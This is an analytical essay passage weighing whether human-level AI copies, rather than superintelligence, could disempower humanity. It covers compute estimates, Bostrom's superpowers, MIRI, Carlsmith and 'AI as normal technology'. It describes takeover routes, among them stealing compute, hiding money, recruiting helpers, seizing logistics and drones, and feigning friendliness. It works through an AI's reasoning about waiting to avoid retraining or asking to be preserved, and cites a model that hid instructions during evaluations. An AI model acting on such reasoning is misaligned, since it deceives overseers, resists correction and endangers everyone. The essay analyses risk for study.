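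A real training run gives a very different result. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. If each copy needs the same compute to run as before, that much could run about 160,000 copies for a year. Working around the clock, they would do the work of about 700,000 full-time employees who each work 2,000 hours a year.

Karnofsky's figure is about 2,000 times as large, all because of C. The size of the first population therefore depends on how much hardware the developer needed for training. If human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train, the developer will already own enough computers to run as many copies as a large country has people. If better methods make it possible with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it may arrive much sooner, but the first developer will be able to run only about as many copies as a very big company has employees. People who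 expect human-level AI soon, from hardware like today's, should therefore not also assume that it will start with hundreds of millions of copies.

The computing needed to run each copy is just as uncertain. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP to produce a token, which is a word or part of a word. They put human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. A copy of GPT-5 producing tokens at that rate would need at most a twentieth of the computing that Karnofsky assumed.

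But a GPT-5 token may be worth less than a word of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, or 28 to 280 per second of human work. The table shows how much these choices matter.

| Assumptions | Training computing (FLOP) | Running cost per copy (FLOP per second) | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's 2022 figures | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | About 300 million |
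| Grok 4's training, Karnofsky's running cost | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁴ | About 160,000 |
| Grok 4's training, GPT-5 at the speed of human thought | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹² | 3 to 19 million |
| Grok 4's training, GPT-5 at its rate on software tasks | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10¹² to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 95,000 to 6 million |

GPT-5 is not a human-level AI, and a human-level model might need more compute to run. The formula also assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it. They are usually less efficient at running it, so the true numbers would be somewhat lower.

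Companies also have hardware besides what they use for training. Denain and his colleagues estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers", each working eight hours a day, on tasks that AI could already do. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's gives only about 100,000. The estimate assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, but its stock has probably grown since, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a figure of about 1.7 million. As that title suggests, most of the world's AI hardware is outside the leading laboratories, so an AI that could rent or steal computers would have many to choose from.

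Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which make up about 40% of the world's supply of AI computing, could produce about 500 million tokens a second from Kimi K2.6, a large open model, when each request includes a lot of text to read, as long agent jobs often do. If a human-level AI needed as much computing per token as Kimi K2.6 and used tokens at GPT-5's rate on software tasks, those chips could run roughly 2 to 18 million copies. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold each year, which would turn 10 million copies into more than a billion in four years. But demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year, so the copies would have to compete with paying customers for the chips.

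Some scenarios for the near future involve more thinking than this. Amodei imagines a country of 50 million people, each much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, that can take ten mental steps for every one that other countries take. He gives it "a fairly good shot at taking over the world", which is a claim about weak capability. His geniuses are also well above Karnofsky's human level and closer to AGI in Dung's sense. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use just 6% of its computing to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which equals the thinking time of 50 million people.

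Fleets of agents at work today are much smaller. Soni's Reuters article, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal research and engineering platform in August 2026. The count leaves out customers' use of Claude and covers only what Anthropic chose to run on one platform, so the company could probably run many more. But none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. An agent that needs a person to set its direction and correct it is not yet equivalent to one of Karnofsky's workers, so the 30,000 agents should not be counted as 30,000 people.

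Karnofsky thinks humanity has a problem once the number of AI copies is roughly comparable to the number of people. The early populations would be far smaller than that, since even 7 million copies is only 0.14% of the roughly 5 billion people of working age. His argument therefore needs the number of copies to grow rapidly, and people might act while it is growing. Grace (2022) similarly argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that if it takes decades before AI does most of the world's thinking, people will have long experience of its attempts to gain power before it becomes really dangerous.

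But the copies don't have to outnumber everyone at once. A population of 160,000 could be far too small to govern the world and still large enough to overwhelm the few people in a position to notice what it was doing. The leading AI companies together employ around 10,000 people, by Epoch AI's estimate, and only some of them do research. Karnofsky suggests the copies might be able to take control of people's weapons if they greatly outnumbered the humans working on cybersecurity.

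### Culture and institutions

Contrary to the usual explanation, Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks humans rule over other mammals mainly because they share what they discover and build on it over generations. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, a 21st-century American of average intelligence. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because he has the results of other people's thinking, along with banks, instant messaging and millions of people to trade with, and even a genius today lives much like anyone else.

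If she is right, the mammal comparison fails for a single AI, because one system somewhat smarter than any human could not be expected to match what human society can do. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI twice as clever as von Neumann would not have built the bomb alone.

The objection weakens the argument from numbers much less, and may even support it. If power comes from large groups that share knowledge, then many AI copies would have what makes humans powerful, because they could read most of what people have written and pass on new discoveries instantly. Grace herself guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating. The 160,000 copies from the Grok 4 calculation would outnumber the Manhattan Project's workforce.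 But most of that workforce built and operated the project's plants, which copies without bodies could not do by themselves, and some of what factory staff know is not written down.

Grace has another reason for doubt, which is harder to answer by pointing to the number of AIs. People draw on society's power through their jobs, legal rights, money and reputation, and humans may not give AI any of these. If the copies invent something, their owners can sell it and keep the proceeds. The copies would then do a great deal of valuable work without becoming any more powerful, while their owners might become very rich.

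Karnofsky's copies get around this by breaking the rules. They steal computing power, hide money and use human helpers to sign contracts. That may work, but they lose some of society's benefits. A secret organisation cannot sue a supplier who cheats it or advertise for engineers, and each new helper might go to the police. The more openly people let AI own property and run businesses, the less the copies would have to do in secret.

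Grace also doubts that intelligence generally beats other advantages, noting that elephants do not rule over gnats and that an IQ of 130 is apparently worth only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year in extra income. These examples are weaker evidence about AI that is trying to seize power. A clever employee competes for a salary under laws that stop anyone from taking much more, and she cannot make a million copies of herself. Still, the examples are a good reason not to assume that any lead in intelligence, however small, eventually brings control.

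Companies are a harder test of this view. They can do things that no individual can, they pursue their own goals, and many of them seek power, but people do not usually expect them to end civilisation. Grace argues that the standard case for catastrophe from AI would apply to them as well. She considers the reply that companies are made up of people, who can rein them in. A company that planned to overthrow the government would need thousands of employees to go along with it, and many would refuse or talk to a journalist. An organisation of AI copies would not face that problem if the copies shared its goals. The history of companies therefore becomes less reassuring as AI takes over their employees' work.

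Like Carlsmith, Grace points out that people would have the best AI tools of the time on their side. This is a strong reply if those tools are reliable, but a much weaker one if they are copies of the same model as the AIs trying to take over, because Karnofsky expects all the copies to turn against people together.

### Putting a sudden workforce to work

In Karnofsky's scenario for 2036, hundreds of millions of workers appear within about a year, and it is not obvious that anyone could use them. A manager at a trading firm with a million new employees would need to work out who does what, who checks the results and who settles disagreements. A thousand analysts need much more organisation than a thousand robots digging in a mine, because the analysts have to do tasks in the right order and avoid contradicting one another in front of customers and regulators.

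Ideas also take time to become products. The copies might design a new medicine in a week, but somebody still has to make it, test it on patients and get it approved, and rival companies may lobby against it. Other laboratories might build human-level AI of their own before the first developer had earned much. If so, the cycle of copies earning money to pay for more copies would be slower than Karnofsky suggests.

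The management problem may be less serious than it looks. People will probably have used weaker AI for years before human-level AI arrives, so companies will have had time to reorganise around it. Copies could also manage other copies, and many research questions can be split easily among separate teams. The objection is also mostly about whether humans could make good use of the workforce, and copies preparing a takeover would not have to please customers or wait for a regulator. They would still have to test a new kind of weapon, though, and having more copies would not shorten the wait for an experiment's results.

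The scenario also doesn't require hundreds of millions of copies. A few hundred thousand with good access and little opposition might be more dangerous than a hundred million under close supervision. Competition between countries could help give them that access. A government that regarded human-level AI as a strategic weapon might put it in a fortified site with its own power supply and guards, to protect it from spies and missiles. The AI would then already have a defended base if it turned against people.

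### AI that is strong in only a few fields

An AI might not have to be good at everything to disempower humanity. Some skills, such as writing novels, wouldn't matter, and it could make up for some weaknesses by using other resources. An AI that was excellent at hacking but clumsy with people could steal money and hire someone with better social skills. One that was excellent at persuasion could find engineers to do its technical work. This is why Dung includes many kinds of powerful AI in his claim.

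An AI that is only slightly better than the best human can also outperform humanity as a whole. Grace gives the example of math problems graded by difficulty. If several people can solve problems at level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10, then human society can't solve one either. The first AI to do so can be only slightly better than the best mathematician and still do something that all of humanity cannot. If designing some new weapon were a problem of this kind, an AI that was superior in only one field of research might gain an advantage that no number of human experts could match.

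On the other hand, a plan with several necessary steps may fail at the weakest one. Suppose a takeover requires an AI to get money, break into servers, recruit helpers, build a weapon and stay hidden until the end. If it has a 90% chance at each step, given success at the others, its overall chance is about 59%. If its chance at one step falls to 10%, its overall chance falls below 7%, and even perfect performance at the other four would raise that only to 10%. Hiring people or using other AI systems can make up for some weaknesses, but an AI with poor judgement may choose the wrong helpers and never notice that it has been caught.

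Hacking and persuasion would matter most early in Karnofsky's scenario, when the copies need money, servers and human helpers. An AI might not have to be an exceptional hacker to get through this stage. In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky says he has the impression that security holes are widespread and that reasonably competent people can find many of them.

Persuasion could get an AI things that hacking cannot. Grace imagines AI systems that own nothing, cannot vote and face general suspicion, but speak very persuasively. People might willingly give them power after hearing moving claims that they are a suffering, oppressed minority. The main obstacle in her scenario is the widespread understanding that they want power for pointless ends.

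Neither persuasion nor hacking would be enough for the whole plan. Persuading someone to rent out a server is easier than getting them to hide it for a year while the police search for it. Staff who notice an attack on their network can unplug it. Later the copies would also have to build weapons or hold territory, which takes other abilities.

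## The view that only superintelligence could succeed

Many people have wanted to rule the world, and none has managed it. The essay *How dangerous is human-level AI?* considers which of the reasons they failed would also stop an AI that understood the world and planned about as well as a person. Most of the practical reasons would also stop such an AI, at least while there was only one copy of it.

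A human-level AI might start with little money or equipment. It could open an online business, but so could anyone else, so it should expect average profits. If one human-level AI exists, others probably do too, and they may already have taken the easy opportunities. Partners would want a share of its gains, and people tend to unite against anyone who gets too far ahead. Until it has copied itself, people can defeat it by deleting its files, which is much easier than killing a human. To make itself smarter, it would need to match human engineers at machine learning, and at first it would make progress no faster than they do.

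An AI short of superintelligence would also make mistakes in front of people who can study it. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the dangers of AI by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example from research that Anthropic published in January 2024. A model with secret instructions hid them during evaluations and calculated when to lie so that the company would release it, but it calculated badly. People who catch a model doing this can retrain it or switch it off. MIRI instead argues that the clumsiness of early attempts leads observers to conclude too soon that the behaviour is harmless.

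One reader of *How dangerous is human-level AI?* commented that would-be rulers may face a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping them, rather than a single insuperable barrier. An AI's chance of getting past all of them would then be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The reader thought that one of a thousand such AIs might succeed, but the chance would be only about 4% if their attempts were independent. Cutting the risk at each obstacle to 0.1% would give a single AI a 37% chance, and cutting it to 0.01% would give it 90%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a takeover could be almost hopeless for a human-level AI and likely for one that fails a hundred times less often at each obstacle. Running more copies would help much less than this increase in reliability, unless the copies can catch one another's mistakes.

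The essay itself doesn't conclude that only a superintelligence could succeed. It treats human-level AI as already dangerous, because individual humans can be dangerous and software has advantages over them. It also suggests that an AI as capable as the best humans might easily get around many of these obstacles.

### Bostrom's superpowers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives a fuller account of what a superintelligence would have that a human-level AI lacks. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, he lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world:

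- intelligence amplification, for making itself smarter
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for a takeover

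An AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation in that field. A system that could out-hack every company, government and security team put together would have the hacking superpower, but the best hacker in the world does not. One superpower can also lead to others, because an AI that was good enough at AI research could build the social skills it lacked.

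Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes more and more useful for improving itself. Second, once it does most of that work, an intelligence explosion follows, and it may acquire any superpowers it still lacks. Third, it secretly makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly so that nobody shuts it down, and escapes if it needs to. Fourth, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

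An AI that can do this has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. In the definition Carlsmith quotes, this means a large enough lead, in technology and other areas, to achieve "complete world domination". The AI could then form what *Superintelligence* calls a singleton, a world order with only one effective agency at the highest level of decision-making.

Bostrom's definitions don't imply that only a superintelligence could take over. He defines superpowers relative to the rest of civilisation, which doesn't require a single brilliant mind. A population of AGIs with a much larger economy than humanity's would have the superpower of economic productivity, even if each member were ordinary. People have also used superior technology to conquer others without being more intelligent. In the sixteenth century, a Spanish force that began with a few hundred men brought down the Aztec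 empire, although smallpox and many thousands of local allies contributed much to the victory.

Another of Bostrom's ideas, the "wise singleton sustainability threshold", suggests that if an AI needs superintelligence at all, it needs it to defeat its opponents. The threshold is the level of ability that a patient, internally united ruler with no opponents would need to take over much of the reachable universe. Bostrom thinks it is low and that humans already meet it, which implies that an AI would need little more than human intelligence to make use of a victory.

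How strong those opponents are also affects whether superintelligence is enough. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's conclusions about what such a system would do depend on its having no intellectual peers and on people not having arranged effective safety measures in advance. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts the link between intelligence and power altogether. Bostrom attributes humanity's power to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity, but Davis points out that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. A supercomputer might therefore compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse, without the kind of power humans have over other animals. If Davis is right, even a superintelligence might fail, and the case that AGI could succeed is weaker still.

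### Whether superintelligence is necessary or only sufficient

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. This would make superintelligence sufficient for disaster but not necessary, since a less capable AI might also be able to cause one.

Some sentences in MIRI's essay do sound like the stronger claim that only superintelligence could succeed. The essay calls lower levels of capability "passively safe", says that an AI's resistance to interference may be only a nuisance while the AI is less intelligent than humans, and describes the arrival of superintelligence as the point of no return. But it never argues that a large population of AGIs would lose. MIRI has little need to settle that question, because it expects AI with human-level generality to lead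 quickly to superintelligence.

MIRI's argument that a superintelligence would win also gives some support to the view that AI wouldn't need superintelligence. As a minimum, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would do about 200 years of thinking every week, and MIRI argues that they would defeat humanity for the same reason a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one. These scientists are no cleverer than the best humans, so if they would win, speed and numbers can be enough, which is close to what Karnofsky believes.

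Thinking 10,000 times faster than humans is well beyond most estimates for early AGI, though. At Amodei's 10 to 100 times human speed, an AGI would do between ten weeks and two years of thinking in a week. MIRI also accepts that thinking 10,000 times faster would not make technology advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. It expects fast thinkers to rely on careful planning and simulation, as designers of space probes do, and to prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which they could test quickly. Slower AGIs could use the same methods, but people would have far longer to notice and respond.

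Yudkowsky and Soares put less emphasis on the number of AIs than Karnofsky does. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, part of the book's online supplement, they reply that the intuition behind this question makes sense for humans but may not apply to AI. They argue that one running AI need not be comparable to one person, so an AI with superior minds would not have to start with many of them. A superintelligence could also quickly acquire something like a civilisation of its own.

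Yet the extinction story in their book begins with an advanced reasoning model, not an all-powerful machine. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic finishes training the model, Sable, in the near future. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes for a video version of the story, explains that Sable has several abilities that the best models of the time lacked but could plausibly have within a few years, such as reasoning in raw numerical vectors instead of ordinary language. A story is weak evidence about what would happen, but this one is good evidence that its authors think the trouble could start with a system not far ahead of existing ones.

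Malo Bourgon of MIRI was more cautious on the podcast Clearer Thinking about whether superintelligence would be enough. He said that, in principle, a superintelligence as far above people as people are above ants would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. This is easy to accept when the gap is that large, but it leaves open what a system only somewhat above human level could do.

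### A few years with human-level AI first

According to a Lawfare review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether a misaligned AI would succeed and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. Commenters on MIRI's essay argued at length about the second question.

A MIRI essay used Go to show how quickly AI can pass through the human range. Within about a year, computers went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the strongest. Critics objected that Go was unusual, and that progress in chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming had been slower. A defender of the essay made a weaker claim, that people usually can no longer compete within a handful of years after AI begins to rival professionals.

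The critics thought this change mattered much more than it seemed to. If AI roughly matches people at software engineering, AI research and computer security several years before wildly superhuman AI arrives, people could use the earlier systems to improve their defences and study how AI goes wrong. One critic estimated that a three-year gap would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely.

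One defender answered with the example of a city that raises a dragon. People can learn a lot from a baby dragon, but once it is strong enough to burn the city, what they learned has to work the first time, whether the dragon took a day or a decade to grow. Suppose two dozen things differ between the safe period and the dangerous one. If people see early signs of 12 and imagine another 6, the other 6 could still cause failure. The critic replied that whether failure becomes likely depends on which conditions change. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. The level of capability at which an AI could take over might differ from the level at which safety methods stop working.

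Both sides were mainly discussing a later takeover by much stronger AI. But the window only helps if the human-level systems that exist during it can't take over themselves, or don't try. If Karnofsky is right, people would be asking for help from the same population of AIs that could overthrow them. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that extra time matters only if people use it to change course. For example, governments could require every DNA synthesis laboratory to check that it is not producing anything known to be dangerous, or undertake a huge effort to secure the internet.

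Carlsmith thinks weaker AI might prevent the first superintelligence from having a decisive strategic advantage. The developer's earlier models could have strengthened its security and could help monitor the new system, and rival companies would also have powerful AI. He also finds it unclear how much advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied AIs that are only somewhat better than humans. These points make it harder to argue that superintelligence is sufficient to disempower humanity, but they don't support the claim that it is necessary. If a large population of weaker AIs could hold off a superintelligence, people would be relying on that population and would be in grave danger if its members joined forces against them or stopped working for them.

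### Waiting for a better chance

Even if AGI could take over, the first serious attempt would arguably come from a superintelligence. An AI can probably think of taking over long before it can do it. If it expects to become stronger, it has a good reason to wait, because a failed attempt would alert people, who might delete it. MIRI therefore expects a superintelligent adversary to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively.

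Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over now and would have a 95% chance in a year. If losing its goals would be as bad for it as a failed takeover, waiting is better whenever it has more than about a 5.3% chance of still existing in a year with the same goals. With a 10% risk each month that people retrain or replace it, that chance is about 28%, and waiting gives it a 27% chance of eventual success. Acting now is better only when the monthly risk is above about 22%.

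This argument is about when an AI would try to disempower humanity, and it doesn't show that anything weaker than a superintelligence would fail. An AI that waits for near-certain success could act once it had enough copies, robots or political influence, even if it was no more intelligent than before. It would wait for superintelligence only if nothing less made success likely enough, which is the claim in dispute.

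The argument also assumes that the AI can safely wait. Further training might change its goals, or its developers might abandon it because a rival has released a better model. If its goal is so strange that no later model will share it, either outcome would be catastrophic from its point of view. One writer on AI risk therefore asks what the "minimum viable takeover AI", the least capable system that could make a real attempt, would look like. It might be worse than people at many mental tasks and superhuman at others, with some of the odd weaknesses of present language models. Its attempt would be easier to defeat than a superintelligence's, and people might learn from it.

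Before attempting a takeover, the AI would have to realise that taking over would serve its goals, and be confident enough that it would succeed. One could come well before the other, so an AI might become quite powerful before it considered taking over. It might also learn to protect its goals during training, which would let it wait safely. And it might not mind small changes to those goals. If it valued a successor's victory half as much as its own, waiting could be the better choice even when it was almost certain to be replaced.

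Other people doubt that such an AI would calculate so precisely. Early systems may vary, with some trying too soon and others missing their best chance. But an AI with even a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would have to be very competent and would probably think clearly about most things, though perhaps less clearly about its own future goals.

Instead of attempting a takeover, a weak AI could trade with people, ask for legal rights, or write down the case for its goals so that the arguments survive its deletion. Most humans pursue what they want in ways like these because they are much weaker than everyone else combined. The writer who proposed the minimum viable takeover AI largely accepted this point, and agreed that a takeover is much less attractive to an AI that is unlikely to succeed.

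But negotiating is also dangerous for the AI. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* points out that an AI that offered not to seize power would reveal that it had considered doing so, which would give people a strong reason to switch it off. Neither side could easily check that the other would keep the bargain. An AI could avoid some of these problems by asking for something modest, such as a promise that its developers will store a copy of it, without mentioning that it might otherwise seize power.

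### Being able to take over and having a reason to try

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) lists conditions an AI must meet before it would rationally attempt a takeover. The AI must be able to make and compare plans, its behaviour must follow from its planning, and it must stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also consider takeover as an option. Its goals must include some outcome in the world, and it must care about a period long enough to seize power and then use it. For example, an AI that only wants to fetch coffee in the next five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

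Even an AI that meets all these conditions may prefer to leave people in charge. Carlsmith lists five factors that affect the choice. A rough way to combine them is that the AI will attempt a takeover if

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Here p is its chance of success and A is its ambition, meaning how much it values the world it would rule. I is its inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, such as lying or killing. F is how bad a failed attempt would be for it, and S is how satisfied it would be with its best peaceful option.

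If A − I is 10, F is 20 and S is 1, the AI will make an attempt only when its chance of success is above 70%. If it had much less to gain, with A − I at 1.1, it would need a chance above 99.5%. A superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage might have such a chance, so even a faint preference for ruling could be enough to motivate an attempt. This explains how Bostrom can imagine an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has produced at least one paperclip. Carlsmith adds that a system with many easy routes to power could probably find one that its inhibitions did not rule out.

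The same calculation can favour an attempt by a much weaker AI. If people are about to delete the AI anyway, S may be close to zero and the AI may lose almost nothing by failing, so a 5% chance of success could be worth taking.

Of the five factors, only p directly measures what an AI could do if it tried. The classic argument focuses on superintelligence partly because the other four factors matter much less when p is close to 1, and Carlsmith thinks the argument becomes far more complicated without that assumption. This is a good reason to use a superintelligence as the example when arguing that AI would try to take over, but it doesn't show that an AGI would fail if it tried.

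### An obstacle that numbers can't overcome

To show that superintelligence is necessary, someone would have to identify an obstacle common to every route to permanent disempowerment and explain why a superintelligence could overcome it when many copies of a human-level AI could not. A lack of money or servers is not such an obstacle, because a large population of copies could earn or steal them. The failure of every human who has tried to rule the world doesn't show that such an obstacle exists either, since none of them could copy themselves.

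Superintelligence might be necessary if, for example, the only weapon that could reliably defeat humanity depends on an idea that no human-level mind would reach, even after centuries of work. But people already know how to make nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens, so it is hard to be confident that a takeover would require such an idea.

Secrecy is a better candidate, because a secret is harder to keep when more copies know it. If 100,000 copies all knew about a plot, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving it away in a year, there would be ten leaks on average, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 22,000. A single superintelligence that hardly ever made a mistake could do much better. But most of the copies might not need to know about the plot until the end, and people may ignore the leaks or fail to agree on what to do about them.

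Other AI may be the hardest obstacle for copies of a human-level AGI. If an equally large and capable population of AGIs defended people, the attackers would have no advantage in speed, numbers or skill, but a superintelligence might still find a plan that none of the defenders could foresee. The obstacle would disappear if the defending AGIs changed sides.

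## The view that control given to AI matters more than its intelligence

An AI's intelligence affects the world only through things it can use, such as money, machines, official positions and weapons, or through people who use theirs on its behalf. Some authors conclude that no level of intelligence is by itself the threshold for disempowering humanity, and that how much control people give AI matters more. Some of them find this reassuring because people can decide what to hand over, while others are alarmed because they expect people to hand over nearly everything.

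### The same AI in two jobs

Suppose a model about as capable as a good senior official tries to make a country's government obey it by cutting off food to the capital. In one version, it advises the transport ministry, running on a computer with no network connection and writing a report every morning. It would have to disguise its plan as good advice. If five officials must approve the plan, and each independently has an even chance of noticing the danger, all five will approve it only about 3% of the time.

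In the other version, the same model runs the country's logistics and flies its army's drones. It assigns fuel and sends out trains and lorries without anyone's approval. It can stop deliveries and threaten the engineers who come to disconnect it. If the shops hold three days of food and staff would need three weeks to restart deliveries by hand, the government may have to negotiate. The attempt would probably fail if staff needed only two days and soldiers could ground the drones.

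The model is equally intelligent in both jobs, but its intelligence still matters in each. An adviser with a 90% chance of persuading each official would have a 59% chance of getting all five approvals. An operator that doesn't understand its situation, such as a scheduling program with a bug, could leave the capital without food but couldn't stop anyone from repairing the program. Access and ability can each make up for some lack of the other. The dispute is about how easily an AI could use its intelligence to gain access, and how much access people will give it anyway.

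### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan with Sayash Kapoor, makes the reassuring case that more capable AI need not be more powerful. It defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation largely determine how much power a capable model gets. People who worry about superintelligence, as *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains, tend to assume that more capable models will inevitably be more powerful.

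They also expect AI to spread slowly. Narayanan divides the process into four stages, in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, early users try them, and people and organisations adapt. Language models, for example, led to code editors, which let individuals build simple apps for themselves. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), he and Kapoor say that each stage has its own speed limits. Users take time to learn, and organisations and laws usually take longer to change. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

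Safety concerns further slow the development and adoption of AI where mistakes could cause harm. AlphaZero mastered its games in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not gather data by putting unsafe cars on the roads. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Institutions that predict crime or child abuse still mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old.

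Usage figures can also overstate how fast people are adopting AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They argue that human ability comes largely from tools, which improve and now include AI, so biology does not fix human performance. In their view, few real tasks are like chess, where sheer computation lets a machine far surpass people. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

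Recursive self-improvement does not change their conclusion much, because redesigning itself does not give an AI a permit, a factory or a government post. But they say in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement happens. They also think that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that such control does not look particularly hard. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes that people can control advanced AI like any other tool without technical breakthroughs.

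An AI may be able to gain control without persuading anyone to act against their own interests, so the prediction about persuasion is less reassuring than it sounds. A shipping company that lets an AI direct its fleet to save fuel is giving up control in its own interest, without being tricked. An AI that wanted to control the fleet would only have to do its job well until the company put it in charge.

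### Replies about the speed of adoption

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious adopters of AI, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. The group, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, is mainly concerned with AI laboratories, governments and armies. Laboratories face little regulation and know how to use their own models. If a laboratory used its models to build a superintelligence, the superintelligence could help remove the other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape.

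The two sides even disagree about how much doctors use AI now. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The figures measure different things, so both may be right. But neither measures control, because a doctor who asks for a second opinion still decides on the treatment.

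AI Futures Project also doubts that learning has to be slow. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so a machine that learned as efficiently from data would not need two decades. That weakens the argument from self-driving cars, though a car that learned quickly would still need a regulator's approval. The group answers the claim that superintelligence is meaningless by pointing to a parody paper, which uses similar arguments to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define in some cases, but some machines, such as jumbo jets, are clearly larger than people.

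AI could transform the average workplace slowly and still be dangerous if one army or laboratory gave it too much control early on. But the cautious majority of institutions would still run their own ports, banks and weapons, which would make it harder for an AI to go from controlling one institution to controlling everyone. Slow adoption is therefore some protection against a takeover, but much less than one would infer from average adoption rates.

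### From intelligence to resources

One critic complains that takeover scenarios, including Karnofsky's, hardly explain how an AI would turn intelligence into resources. They assume that it could speed up science, yet progress has not obviously accelerated even though the number of academic articles per year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years. An artificial scientist can't run experiments against itself the way AlphaZero played games. New weapons also need factories, materials, tests and know-how that people gain only by building things. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford took about ten to build and fit out.

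The critic is equally doubtful that an AI could recruit people. Leaders such as Napoleon won loyalty partly through their presence and achievements, which an AI that sends text messages would lack. If it used a human front man, it would depend on him. If it relied on bribes, governments could freeze its accounts.

Defenders of the scenarios reply that the number and intelligence of researchers are surely major factors in science, though not the only ones. In many industries, costs fall predictably as effort and investment accumulate, and AI that thinks and communicates faster would also build up ideas faster. The fifteen years needed for a peacetime fighter programme are a poor guide to how quickly anyone could make a cheaper or cruder weapon. Even so, the critic makes a strong case that an AI starting with nothing would need a lot of time, during which people could notice it.

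The case that AI would need superintelligence to disempower humanity is much weaker if people have already given it resources. An AI that flies an army's drones doesn't have to invent a weapon, and one that pays a company's suppliers already has access to money. An AI's owners might take most of the steps missing from takeover stories for it.

Another sceptic, a computational physicist, argues that an AI would need both the motive and the ability to end humanity's control of its future. The sceptic expects most AGI to lack the ability, as people do, because training removes only the flaws that hurt a system's performance at its job. For example, the chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, which did no harm to his chess. An excellent warehouse manager might likewise be hopeless at deceiving the police.

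In the discussion of this "bullseye" argument, one reader answered that companies will want AI that can plan, defend networks, manage people and run large organisations, and that these skills overlap far more with taking over than chess does. Another reader thought specialists would still win, because a single system would need to be close to the best at all of these things, and no human is. If eight such skills were independent, only one worker in 10²⁴ would be in the top 0.1% in all of them.

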